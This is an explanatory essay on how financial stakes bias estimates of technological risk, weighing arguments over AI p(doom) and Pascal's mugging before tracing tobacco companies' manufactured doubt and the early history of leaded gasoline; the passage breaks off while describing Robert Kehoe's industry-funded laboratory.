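# Industry incentives to understate technological risk, from tobacco and leaded gasoline to AI

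## What is the dispute over self-interest and estimates of AI risk?

Many of the people who argue publicly about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have something to gain from the answer. Some researchers and campaigners warn of *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them state a *p(doom)*, their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics say that giving these estimates brings them donations, jobs and status. But people who build AI and invest in it also have a *financial stake*, because they gain or lose money depending on whether others believe the technology is safe. If self-interest is a reason to doubt high estimates, it seems to be a reason to doubt low ones too.

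People have long suspected that profit distorts claims about safety. Tobacco companies and the makers of leaded gasoline told the public that their products were safe, in some cases despite their own findings. The most deliberate form of this is called *manufactured doubt*, an organised effort to make the evidence of a hazard look less settled than it is. Other industries have faced *false alarms*, warnings that later evidence showed to be mistaken, so a history of corporate denial does not by itself show that current warnings are correct.

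### The mugger's motive

Critics who see fundraising behind the warnings often compare them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone demands payment by citing a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far larger than a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who decides by expected value, multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability, cannot dismiss the threat for that reason alone. The number takes only a few symbols to write, and the standard formal rules that give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities do not shrink the probability nearly as fast as the number grows. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known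 people predicting an AI catastrophe, did not think anyone should pay. He presented the case as an unsolved fault in a way of reasoning that someone might build into an AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the case as a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has supernatural powers and will use them to keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one such day, and would have offered more if Pascal had given a lower probability. The expected return is 100 days, and Pascal, who can see no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet.

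Most people would refuse the mugger without first finding the flaw, because they notice that he gets the money if they believe him. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post pointed to this incentive to lie, and one added that anybody could control a person who gives in to such threats by naming a big enough number. *Adversarial discounting* means giving a claim less weight because the person making it gains if others believe it. How much less depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The mugger would make his threat with or without the powers, so hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind. A *statement against interest*, a claim that harms the speaker's interests if others believe it, is stronger evidence because few people would make it if it were false.

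In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger turns to existential risk and relies on published estimates instead of magic. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any time, about ten quadrillion people could still come to exist. Robert Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, reported that he often heard the mugging comparison when he suggested devoting a career to such risks. He answered that a single voter has only a minute chance of deciding an election, yet people do not regard voting or campaigning as a swindle.

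Others answer that the comparison to Pascal's mugging fails because the people who warn about AI do not claim a tiny probability of disaster. Elliott Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply overlooks the probability that paying changes the outcome. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. The chance of disaster is one half, but a stranger who wants money to influence the toss may have almost no chance of influencing it. Thornley thinks the probability of changing the outcome is not that small for work on AI safety, and if he is right, such work is not a Pascal's mugging. The speaker's motive is a separate issue, because a listener can discount a p(doom) of 30% as readily as one of a trillionth if the speaker profits from the estimate.

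People in the industry who accuse AI companies of exaggerating risk mostly question their motives. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced that it had thwarted a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. When the US senator Chris Murphy expressed concern, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him, "You’re being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). *Regulatory capture* is regulation shaped to serve the firms it covers, for example by keeping out competitors, and LeCun said the purpose was to regulate open-source models out of existence. That same month CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of overhyping the risks to boost the company's reputation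 and business. Amodei replied that people can verify some of what he says now and that the rest depends on the future. By September 2026 the accusation had reached British politics. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, described a debate ranging from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before a stock-market listing.

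LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake. It had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and strict rules on open models would have hurt its business. The rest of the industry has a similar interest. By Rogelberg's figures, Anthropic was valued at $380 billion and OpenAI at an estimated $500 billion in February 2026. A general belief that their products might kill people would put such sums at risk through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Amodei said on CBS News in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. He was conceding that the incentive exists, but the remark also flatters Anthropic, which promotes itself as candid, so it was not entirely against his interest.

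### Baum's forecast of politicized skepticism

In 2018, Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined whether doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could serve political ends. His precedent was the "tobacco strategy", which dates from the arguments of the 1950s over smoking and cancer. Its users claim that the science of a risk is unresolved and that governments should therefore not regulate the product. Industry usually pursues the strategy together with ideological opponents of regulation, and they aim it at officials and the public rather than scientists. It was later used in disputes over acid rain, global warming and the neurological effects of industrial chemicals.

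Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which seeks a better understanding of a question, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public for another purpose. He admitted that the line is blurred, since a person can have both motives for the same statement. He looked at three groups who might have reason to politicize their doubts about superintelligence.

Academics might play down the risk of superintelligence to protect their field. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and the field suffered painful funding cuts. The British Science Research Council, for example, slashed its support after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. Computer scientists who remember such episodes have a reason to play down talk of superintelligence whether or not it is right. Public intellectuals might do so to defend a wider story about the world. Baum's example was the psychologist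 Steven Pinker, whose arguments on the subject he considered poorly informed and who may have put a narrative of human progress ahead of the analysis, though Baum noted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Corporate leaders might do so to avoid regulation. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed skepticism, and one observer guessed that Zuckerberg wanted the public to think of software as tame, though Baum allowed that this might be mere conjecture.

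Baum found little politicized skepticism. The skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and for the most part they did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised after an article he published included a quotation likening Bostrom to Donald Trump. A survey of 45 projects then trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI able to reason across many domains, had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risk. This did not reassure Baum much, because a parent company can contradict its own researchers, as ExxonMobil did when it ran publicity campaigns professing doubt about climate science that its scientists had confirmed. Companies tend to promote doubt only when profits are at stake, and how profitable general AI would be was unclear in 2018, though that has changed a great deal since.

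Baum expected the strategy to work unusually well if it were applied to AI. Outside experts assess the harm from tobacco, but much of the expertise on AI belongs to the people who build it. Skepticism was already well established among computer scientists without industry funding, and their independence would make them persuasive. The question is hard to settle because nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one, whereas climate science rests on fairly simple physics. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks people would use to follow the debate.

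People who cite Baum's analysis as an indictment of industry tend to omit two of its points. He took no side on whether the skeptics were right. He also saw that a company might voice concern about superintelligence, rather than skepticism, to look responsible and so escape regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental virtues. On his account, an AI firm's interests do not determine whether it will play down the risk or voice concern about it.

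### The case against using p(doom) in policy

The best-developed argument against high estimates has little to do with money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on anyone's p(doom), because a state must justify restricting people's freedom and these estimates lack justification. A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, but human extinction through AI has no comparable past cases. A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, which works tolerably for asteroids because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction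 from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Estimates from the upper quarter of AI experts were at least 100 times as high as those from the lower quarter of superforecasters.

Track records cannot settle who is right, because someone who exaggerates rare dangers can still keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecaster F, who always gives the true probability of an event, with forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. G's average score then trails F's by on the order of 0.01² under the logarithmic scoring rule and 0.01³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. Chance moves the scores far more than that, so an observer would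 need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each of them to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, much of the luck would cancel and the logarithmic figure would fall to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still too many to collect in practice.

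They also list reasons why estimates may run high. People enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting as a hobby attracts people who already worry about existential risk. And the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. Most of these reasons involve selection and status rather than payment.

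Critics complained that the essay lists biases that push estimates up and none that push them down. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that downward biases exist but find them less persuasive. They set these biases aside because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictive policies, so the burden of proof falls on high estimates. This is a reasonable argument about who must justify a law, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how large the risk is, because an estimate corrected for errors in only one direction will be wrong. A reader commented below the essay that if the risk is unknowable, governments should want policies that do some good even if it is high, as well as policies that do no harm if it is negligible.

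*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends forecasting, arguing that probabilities let others check who predicts AI progress accurately and that they work alongside scenario planning. The writer has an interest in the matter as a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, and disclosed the job.

### Four ways a stake can lower an estimate

*Understatement* here means giving a lower estimate of a hazard than the available evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Self-interest can produce it in at least four ways, and each leaves different traces.

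An executive can lie by giving a lower estimate of risk in public than the one they hold in private. Comparing the two estimates is the only way to expose the lie, which is why internal memos matter so much in the history of tobacco.

A company can withhold findings without saying anything false. If a laboratory runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven that went well, every published result may be accurate, but the reader's estimate of the risk will still be too low. Leaked documents can reveal the omission, as can a rule that makes companies register their tests beforehand.

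A firm can understate risk without hiding anything, through its choice of which research to fund. If it pays for studies of its product's benefits and neglects the slow or unlikely harms, it leaves a gap in the evidence, and readers easily mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of danger. Even when every scientist is honest, this can produce part of what researchers call the *funding effect*, the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than independent studies do. AI companies had a good deal of this discretion in November 2025, when CBS News reported that they largely policed themselves because Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test for safety.

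The last way is sincere misjudgement. People with a *self-serving bias* err in the direction that benefits them, but believe what they say. Selection can have a similar effect on a whole workforce, since people who think a technology is too dangerous to build tend not to apply for jobs building it. Baum's category of politicized skepticism excludes such people because it depends on the speaker's intent. Their private memos would match their public statements, so if investigators searched the company's files and found no contradictions, that would clear the company of lying, but its estimate would be as doubtful as before.

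## What did tobacco companies know, and what did they tell the public?

Tobacco is the best-documented case of companies saying one thing about a hazard in private and another in public. Leaks and lawsuits made millions of pages of the industry's internal papers public. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the US federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) compared many of these papers with what the companies had told smokers at the time, and found that the companies had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the harm from smoking for decades. Allan Brandt, a historian of medical knowledge, wrote the other main account. He testified for the government (*Written Direct*), so readers might suspect him of favouring its side, but much of his evidence comes from the companies' own files.

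### The evidence by 1953

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that in 1939 two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer. Many people still blamed the rising number of cases on cars, roads and factories. The evidence became much stronger in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed patients with lung cancer and patients with other illnesses in twenty London hospitals. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that heavy, prolonged smoking was common among 684 people with the disease.

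Such studies cannot by themselves prove that smoking causes cancer, because smokers may differ from non-smokers in some other way, an objection that the statistician Ronald Fisher later pressed. Animal experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which animals to expose. In 1953 Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice produced cancers. That November, in a report that the British Ministry of Health did not publish, a panel advising the ministry concluded that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real and that there was a strong presumption that smoking was the cause.

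Kessler dates the scientific consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. A company that called the question open in 1953 was therefore not contradicting settled science, though it might have been contradicting its own staff. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company in February 1953 and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

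### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

The public learned of the research mainly from the press. *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and cigarette consumption and tobacco shares fell. On 15 December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, they feared for the existence of their industry. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Nine days after the meeting, the firm's staff wrote in a memo of "a serious problem of public relations".

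John Hill, the firm's president, thought a flat denial would convince nobody. He persuaded the executives to fund research instead, which would let them amplify the scientists who doubted the link. People in the 1950s respected science highly, so an industry that asked for more of it would look responsible.

The companies also agreed not to compete over safety. None would suggest that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, or claim that a filter or a special tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". The D.C. Circuit quoted that phrase from a planning memo by the public relations firm when it reviewed Kessler's ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). A firm with a safer product normally has good reason to advertise that, which tells customers that the other products are dangerous. The agreement was meant to keep the companies from exposing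 one another in this way.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. It said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes. It added that the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. The companies called their customers' health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund objective research by scientists of national repute.

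Much of this was defensible in January 1954. The hardest sentence to defend was "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." The U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* cites Kessler's finding that the companies had already documented many substances in cigarette smoke that were known to cause cancer. An executive could have known this and still thought the quantities too small to matter, so the advertisement alone is weaker evidence of lying than the companies' later statements.

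### Private findings and public statements

The advertisement announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a new body that the companies funded. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had been president of the University of Michigan and had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Much of the research the committee funded concerned the general biology of cancer, in fields such as immunology, genetics and virology, and had no direct connection with smoking. Even sound research could help the companies, because they publicised the spending as proof of their concern.

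The committee also disputed unwelcome findings. After the Surgeon General reported that cigarette smoke contained benzopyrene, a carcinogen, the committee issued a press release in July 1957 saying scientists had "generally concluded" that benzopyrene in smoke could not cause cancer in smokers. In March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the companies reorganised the committee as the Council for Tobacco Research and announced that independent doctors and scientists would set its research policy. But lawyers chose some of the research. The council paid for "special projects" that, according to evidence summarised by the D.C. Circuit, were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. The companies then cited the scientists as disinterested without revealing who had paid them.

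A second body, the Tobacco Institute, handled publicity and lobbying from 1958. The companies gave it more than $600 million, and their chief executives sat on the committee that made final decisions about its statements. The institute's staff understood the legal danger. One internal document quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice warned of a possible finding "that we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

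The industry's private and public statements contrast most plainly when they are close in date. On 6 July 1961, the Tobacco Institute told newspapers that recent research had weakened the claim that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer. On 15 November, Helmut Wakeham, the research director at Philip Morris, sent a memo to the company's research and development committee. According to Richard Kluger, who wrote a history of the industry, Wakeham's laboratory had confirmed that cigarette smoke contained at least trace amounts of 42 compounds that Wakeham had taken from lists of known carcinogens.

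Eight years later Wakeham briefed Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, on the risk that smoking posed to pregnant women and their infants. Cullman denied any such risk in a 1971 television interview. The D.C. Circuit cited this as an example of direct evidence that an executive had said something he knew to be untrue.

The companies also misled smokers who were trying to protect themselves. By the early 1970s, they knew from their own research that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes made up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. These smokers took in more tar than the advertised figures implied and got little or no health benefit. For some time the companies understood this better than regulators did, and they kept selling the brands as "health reassurance".

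When attention moved to second-hand smoke, the European Environment Agency has reported, the companies used the same methods. They set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to coordinate studies that would look independent, and its influential papers did not disclose the connection to the industry. A similar group, Indoor Air International, presented itself as a learned society, but the law firm Covington & Burling ran it with money from Philip Morris and British American Tobacco.

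### How the companies manufactured doubt

In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, wrote in a memo that "Doubt is our product", and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Three years later Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years. According to a passage of the ruling reproduced by SourceWatch, Panzer called it a "holding strategy" that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

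The companies began by calling for more research. Few scientists would object, since they can nearly always think of another study worth doing. The request also implied that the existing evidence was too weak to act on, and the companies could repeat it indefinitely. In December 1965, almost two years after the Surgeon General's report, the Tobacco Institute was still assuring newspapers that if something in tobacco caused cancer, the industry wanted to find it, "and the sooner the better".

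Some of the money went to studies of other possible causes of lung cancer. Such causes do exist, so the research could be honest and accurate. But each newly suspected cause, even one that accounted for few cases, made smoking look like one possibility among many. By the 1970s, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*, the industry was also secretly funding social scientists to generate controversy about the benefits of smoking and cast doubt on its costs.

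The companies needed people with credentials to express the doubt, because few readers would take a cigarette manufacturer's word for it. They could find such people without bribing anyone to change their mind, since any large profession contains some dissenters. Little, for example, had been sceptical of the link before the companies hired him. Grants and publicity could make a small minority look like half of a divided field, and made it easy for reporters who wanted to quote both sides to find a sceptic.

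The companies also demanded proof that nobody could supply. They dismissed surveys of smokers as mere statistics and experiments on mice as irrelevant to people. Satisfying both objections would have required randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain for decades, which would have been unethical and impractical. By dismissing each kind of evidence separately, the companies avoided asking how likely it was that all of it would point the same way if cigarettes were harmless. Suppose three independent findings are each ten times as probable if smoking causes cancer as if it does not. None is conclusive alone, but the ratios multiply, so together the findings are 1,000 times as probable if smoking causes cancer.

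This last tactic may have had effects beyond tobacco. Stanton Glantz (2011), in *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists*, credits Brandt with documenting how the industry's public relations experts influenced what scientists think counts as proof.

The companies could lose the scientific argument and still succeed if smokers kept smoking. A senior Philip Morris executive described the campaign's purpose as giving smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Annual U.S. sales rose from 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 to 488 billion in 1961. Those figures don't show how much the campaign contributed, because the population was growing and the companies were advertising heavily anyway.

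### Testimony, leaks and the archive

On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. A congressman asked whether they believed nicotine was addictive, and each answered under oath that he believed it was not. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in a confidential 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. They had testified only about their beliefs, which made perjury hard to prove. In 2000 Philip Morris became the first major company to admit that nicotine is addictive.

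The Food and Drug Administration had faced a similar difficulty. Its head at the time, David Kessler (no relation to the judge), wanted to regulate nicotine as a drug, which under American law depended on whether the companies intended it to affect the body. In *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), he told the court that his agency had to gather evidence of that intent.

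Much of that evidence came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed a box of them to Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company went to court to recover the papers but failed, and the university put them online in 1995. The first research based on internal tobacco documents was published the same year. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits that research with changing how public health officials dealt with the industry. Until then, many had treated the companies as partners.

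Meanwhile, state governments were suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies had to hand over documents during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand evidence from the other, and Minnesota's lawyers alone obtained tens of millions of pages. Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza meeting but later joined the campaign, broke with the other companies in 1997. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the states. The admission went against Liggett's own interest because it undercut a defence the whole industry relied on, although Liggett gained a settlement in return. In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to make documents from the lawsuits public. UCSF now keeps more than 14 million tobacco documents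 in a searchable archive.

### The 2006 ruling

The federal government brought its own case in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits. Because the case was civil, the government had to show only that its allegations were more likely true than not.

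Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction and their control of nicotine levels, made false claims about light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and marketing to young people, and suppressed research and documents. She rejected one allegation, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. She also severely criticized their lawyers. Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* reproduces a passage in which she wrote that the lawyers had told scientists which research not to undertake and had devised policies for destroying documents.

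Some evidence disappeared while the case was under way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler imposed sanctions of $2.75 million on Philip Morris in 2004 because eleven executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. The surviving files may therefore make the companies look better than the full record would. A selection of memos could also make them look worse, because anyone who searches millions of pages will find a few damaging sentences in the files of almost any large company. Kessler's findings are less open to this objection. She made more than 4,000 findings of fact after hearing both sides, and on appeal the companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies disagreed with the findings but were not challenging any of them.

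Fraud requires intent, and the appeals judges looked for it in the individual officers who had made or approved each statement. Direct evidence of what executives knew, such as Wakeham's briefing of Cullman, was rare. Kessler mostly inferred this from their positions, reasoning that chief executives and heads of research would have been familiar with their own companies' findings. She called it "absurd to believe" otherwise, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the inference in 2009 when it upheld most of her ruling.

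An outsider in 1965 could see that the tobacco companies disagreed with the Surgeon General, but not whether their executives were lying or had convinced themselves, because their public statements would have been much the same either way. The companies' internal files made it possible to tell, but the companies did not volunteer them. The first large leak came about forty years after the Plaza meeting, and most of the remaining files came out through lawsuits that could compel disclosure.

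Kessler also had to decide how much a witness's interests should count against the testimony. The companies had attacked the government's experts as lifelong members of "the public health community". She thought this as foolish as rejecting the companies' own witnesses because most had earned enormous sums from corporations. A judge with months of testimony and thousands of exhibits can set motives aside and examine what each witness says. Smokers who read the "Frank Statement" in 1954 had no access to the companies' files, so the companies' financial stake was one of the few clues they had to whether the statement was reliable.

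The ruling cost the companies little. The government had at one point sought $280 billion, but an appeals court decided during the trial that the law did not allow it to recover past profits. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, described the outcome as largely a moral victory. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrections. *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, from the American Lung Association, reports that these appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. In December 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a final order requiring the companies to display signs in shops that sell their cigarettes.

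## How did leaded gasoline stay on sale after its danger was known?

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in February 1923. Within two years, workers who made the additive had suffered hallucinations and died, and New York City, Philadelphia and several other places had banned the fuel. It still stayed on the market for about sixty years. The companies concealed some things, as the cigarette makers did, but experts had raised the main objections in public by 1925. The critics lacked evidence, and for the next forty years nearly all the research came from one laboratory funded by the industry.

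### Knock, patents and alcohol

A gasoline engine gets more power from each gallon if its pistons compress the fuel and air harder before the spark lights them. With the gasoline of 1920, harder compression made part of the mixture explode by itself instead of burning smoothly, and drivers heard a knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of *tetraethyl lead*, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of fuel stopped the knock. That dose cost about a penny. GM was far behind Ford in sales and hoped to overtake it with larger, faster cars.

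GM also stood to profit from selling the additive itself. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005). In August 1924 GM, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, joined to sell the additive through the Ethyl Corporation, which held the patents. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, had named the product "ethyl", which kept the word "lead" out of the advertisements.

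Other substances also stopped knock. Ethanol worked as well as lead at 10 to 20% of the fuel, and oil companies already sold blends containing benzene. Ethanol was an old and common chemical, so no company could own it as Ethyl owned the lead additive. Midgley called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 memo. But in April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent knock. That September, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as leaded gasoline or better.

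Kovarik concludes that the companies' denials were false, and the memos support this. Kettering's narrower claim, that alcohol and similar fuels could not treat the large volume of ordinary gasoline, is harder to dismiss. Midgley's figures imply a national market of about six billion gallons a year, so a 10% blend would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol. Price was less of an obstacle. The Ford Motor Company reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, so the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would have cost one or two cents, and it would have replaced some of the gasoline.

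### Poisoned workers

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alice Hamilton, a physician who later taught at Harvard, had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. The director of the division that might have studied the problem objected that this could take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. That December the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, and Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

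GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, trace how the companies tightened their control of the study. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM could comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later Ethyl asked for a clause requiring its approval, and the bureau agreed. The companies also wanted to avoid early publicity, yet in July a GM research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger from exhaust.

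Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers at a DuPont plant called their building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Historians disagree about how many people died in total at the Standard Oil, DuPont and GM plants. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the number at 13 to 15, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

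The companies blamed careless workers. At a press conference on 30 October, Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead, dried them on a handkerchief and said he was taking no chance whatever. About a year earlier he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. A single brief exposure could not show that the product was safe, because the workers had died after repeated exposure, but someone who risks his own health to make a point seems unlikely to be lying.

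The Bureau of Mines released its findings the next day and called the danger to the public "seemingly remote". Hamilton and other critics noted that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. In early 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial that endorsed the fuel's "complete safety" for the public. Readers did not know that its author was Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official known for his independence, or that he was also a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation.

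### The 1925 conference

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the companies, trade unionists and public health experts together in Washington. The companies argued that leaded gasoline would conserve oil, which many people expected to run out within decades, and that industrial progress always carries some risk. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The companies blamed the deaths on poor discipline inside the factories, which they promised to fix.

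Their opponents were more worried about exhaust in the streets. Hamilton asked how anyone could control the whole country the way a manager controls a factory. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down GM's offer to study the additive because it gave him too little freedom, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use the fuel before the government noticed. But neither could point to members of the public whom exhaust had harmed. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in large cities' health statistics would justify a ban, and most public health professionals agreed.

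Some experts were less sure in private that the fuel was safe. Six days before defending it at the conference, Hayhurst told a government official that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who thought lead had no business in the human body. But Hayhurst added that he feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who was studying the additive for Ethyl, wrote to the same official that he was convinced there was some hazard, and asked him to keep the remark confidential.

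Ethyl suspended sales that May, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists, which had about seven months to investigate. Their study compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline with 57 who did not, and with 61 men from factories full of lead dust. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, the committee relied on a laboratory test in which Ethyl found only part of the lead in the exhaust and assumed that 70% had stayed in the engine. An engine cannot keep storing most of the lead from its fuel indefinitely, and independent measurements in the 1960s showed far more lead in city air than the committee had expected.

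In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline. It also warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease that its study could not have detected, and it urged Congress to fund more research. Some members thought the study "half baked", according to Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. The press widely reported that the study had found leaded gasoline safe. Sales resumed, and the government did not fund the research.

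### Robert Kehoe's laboratory

The industry paid for the research instead, and most of the money went to Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired in 1924 to investigate hazards at the plants. Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and the head of the Kettering Laboratory, which the industry built and equipped for him. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) records that the industry also paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

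Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water and that the body could cope with it. He said lead did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. His first evidence that lead was natural came from workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead but still had lead in their bodies. Critics objected that the plant itself had contaminated them. Kehoe then went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in its residents, but he also found it in their dishes and dismissed this as unimportant.

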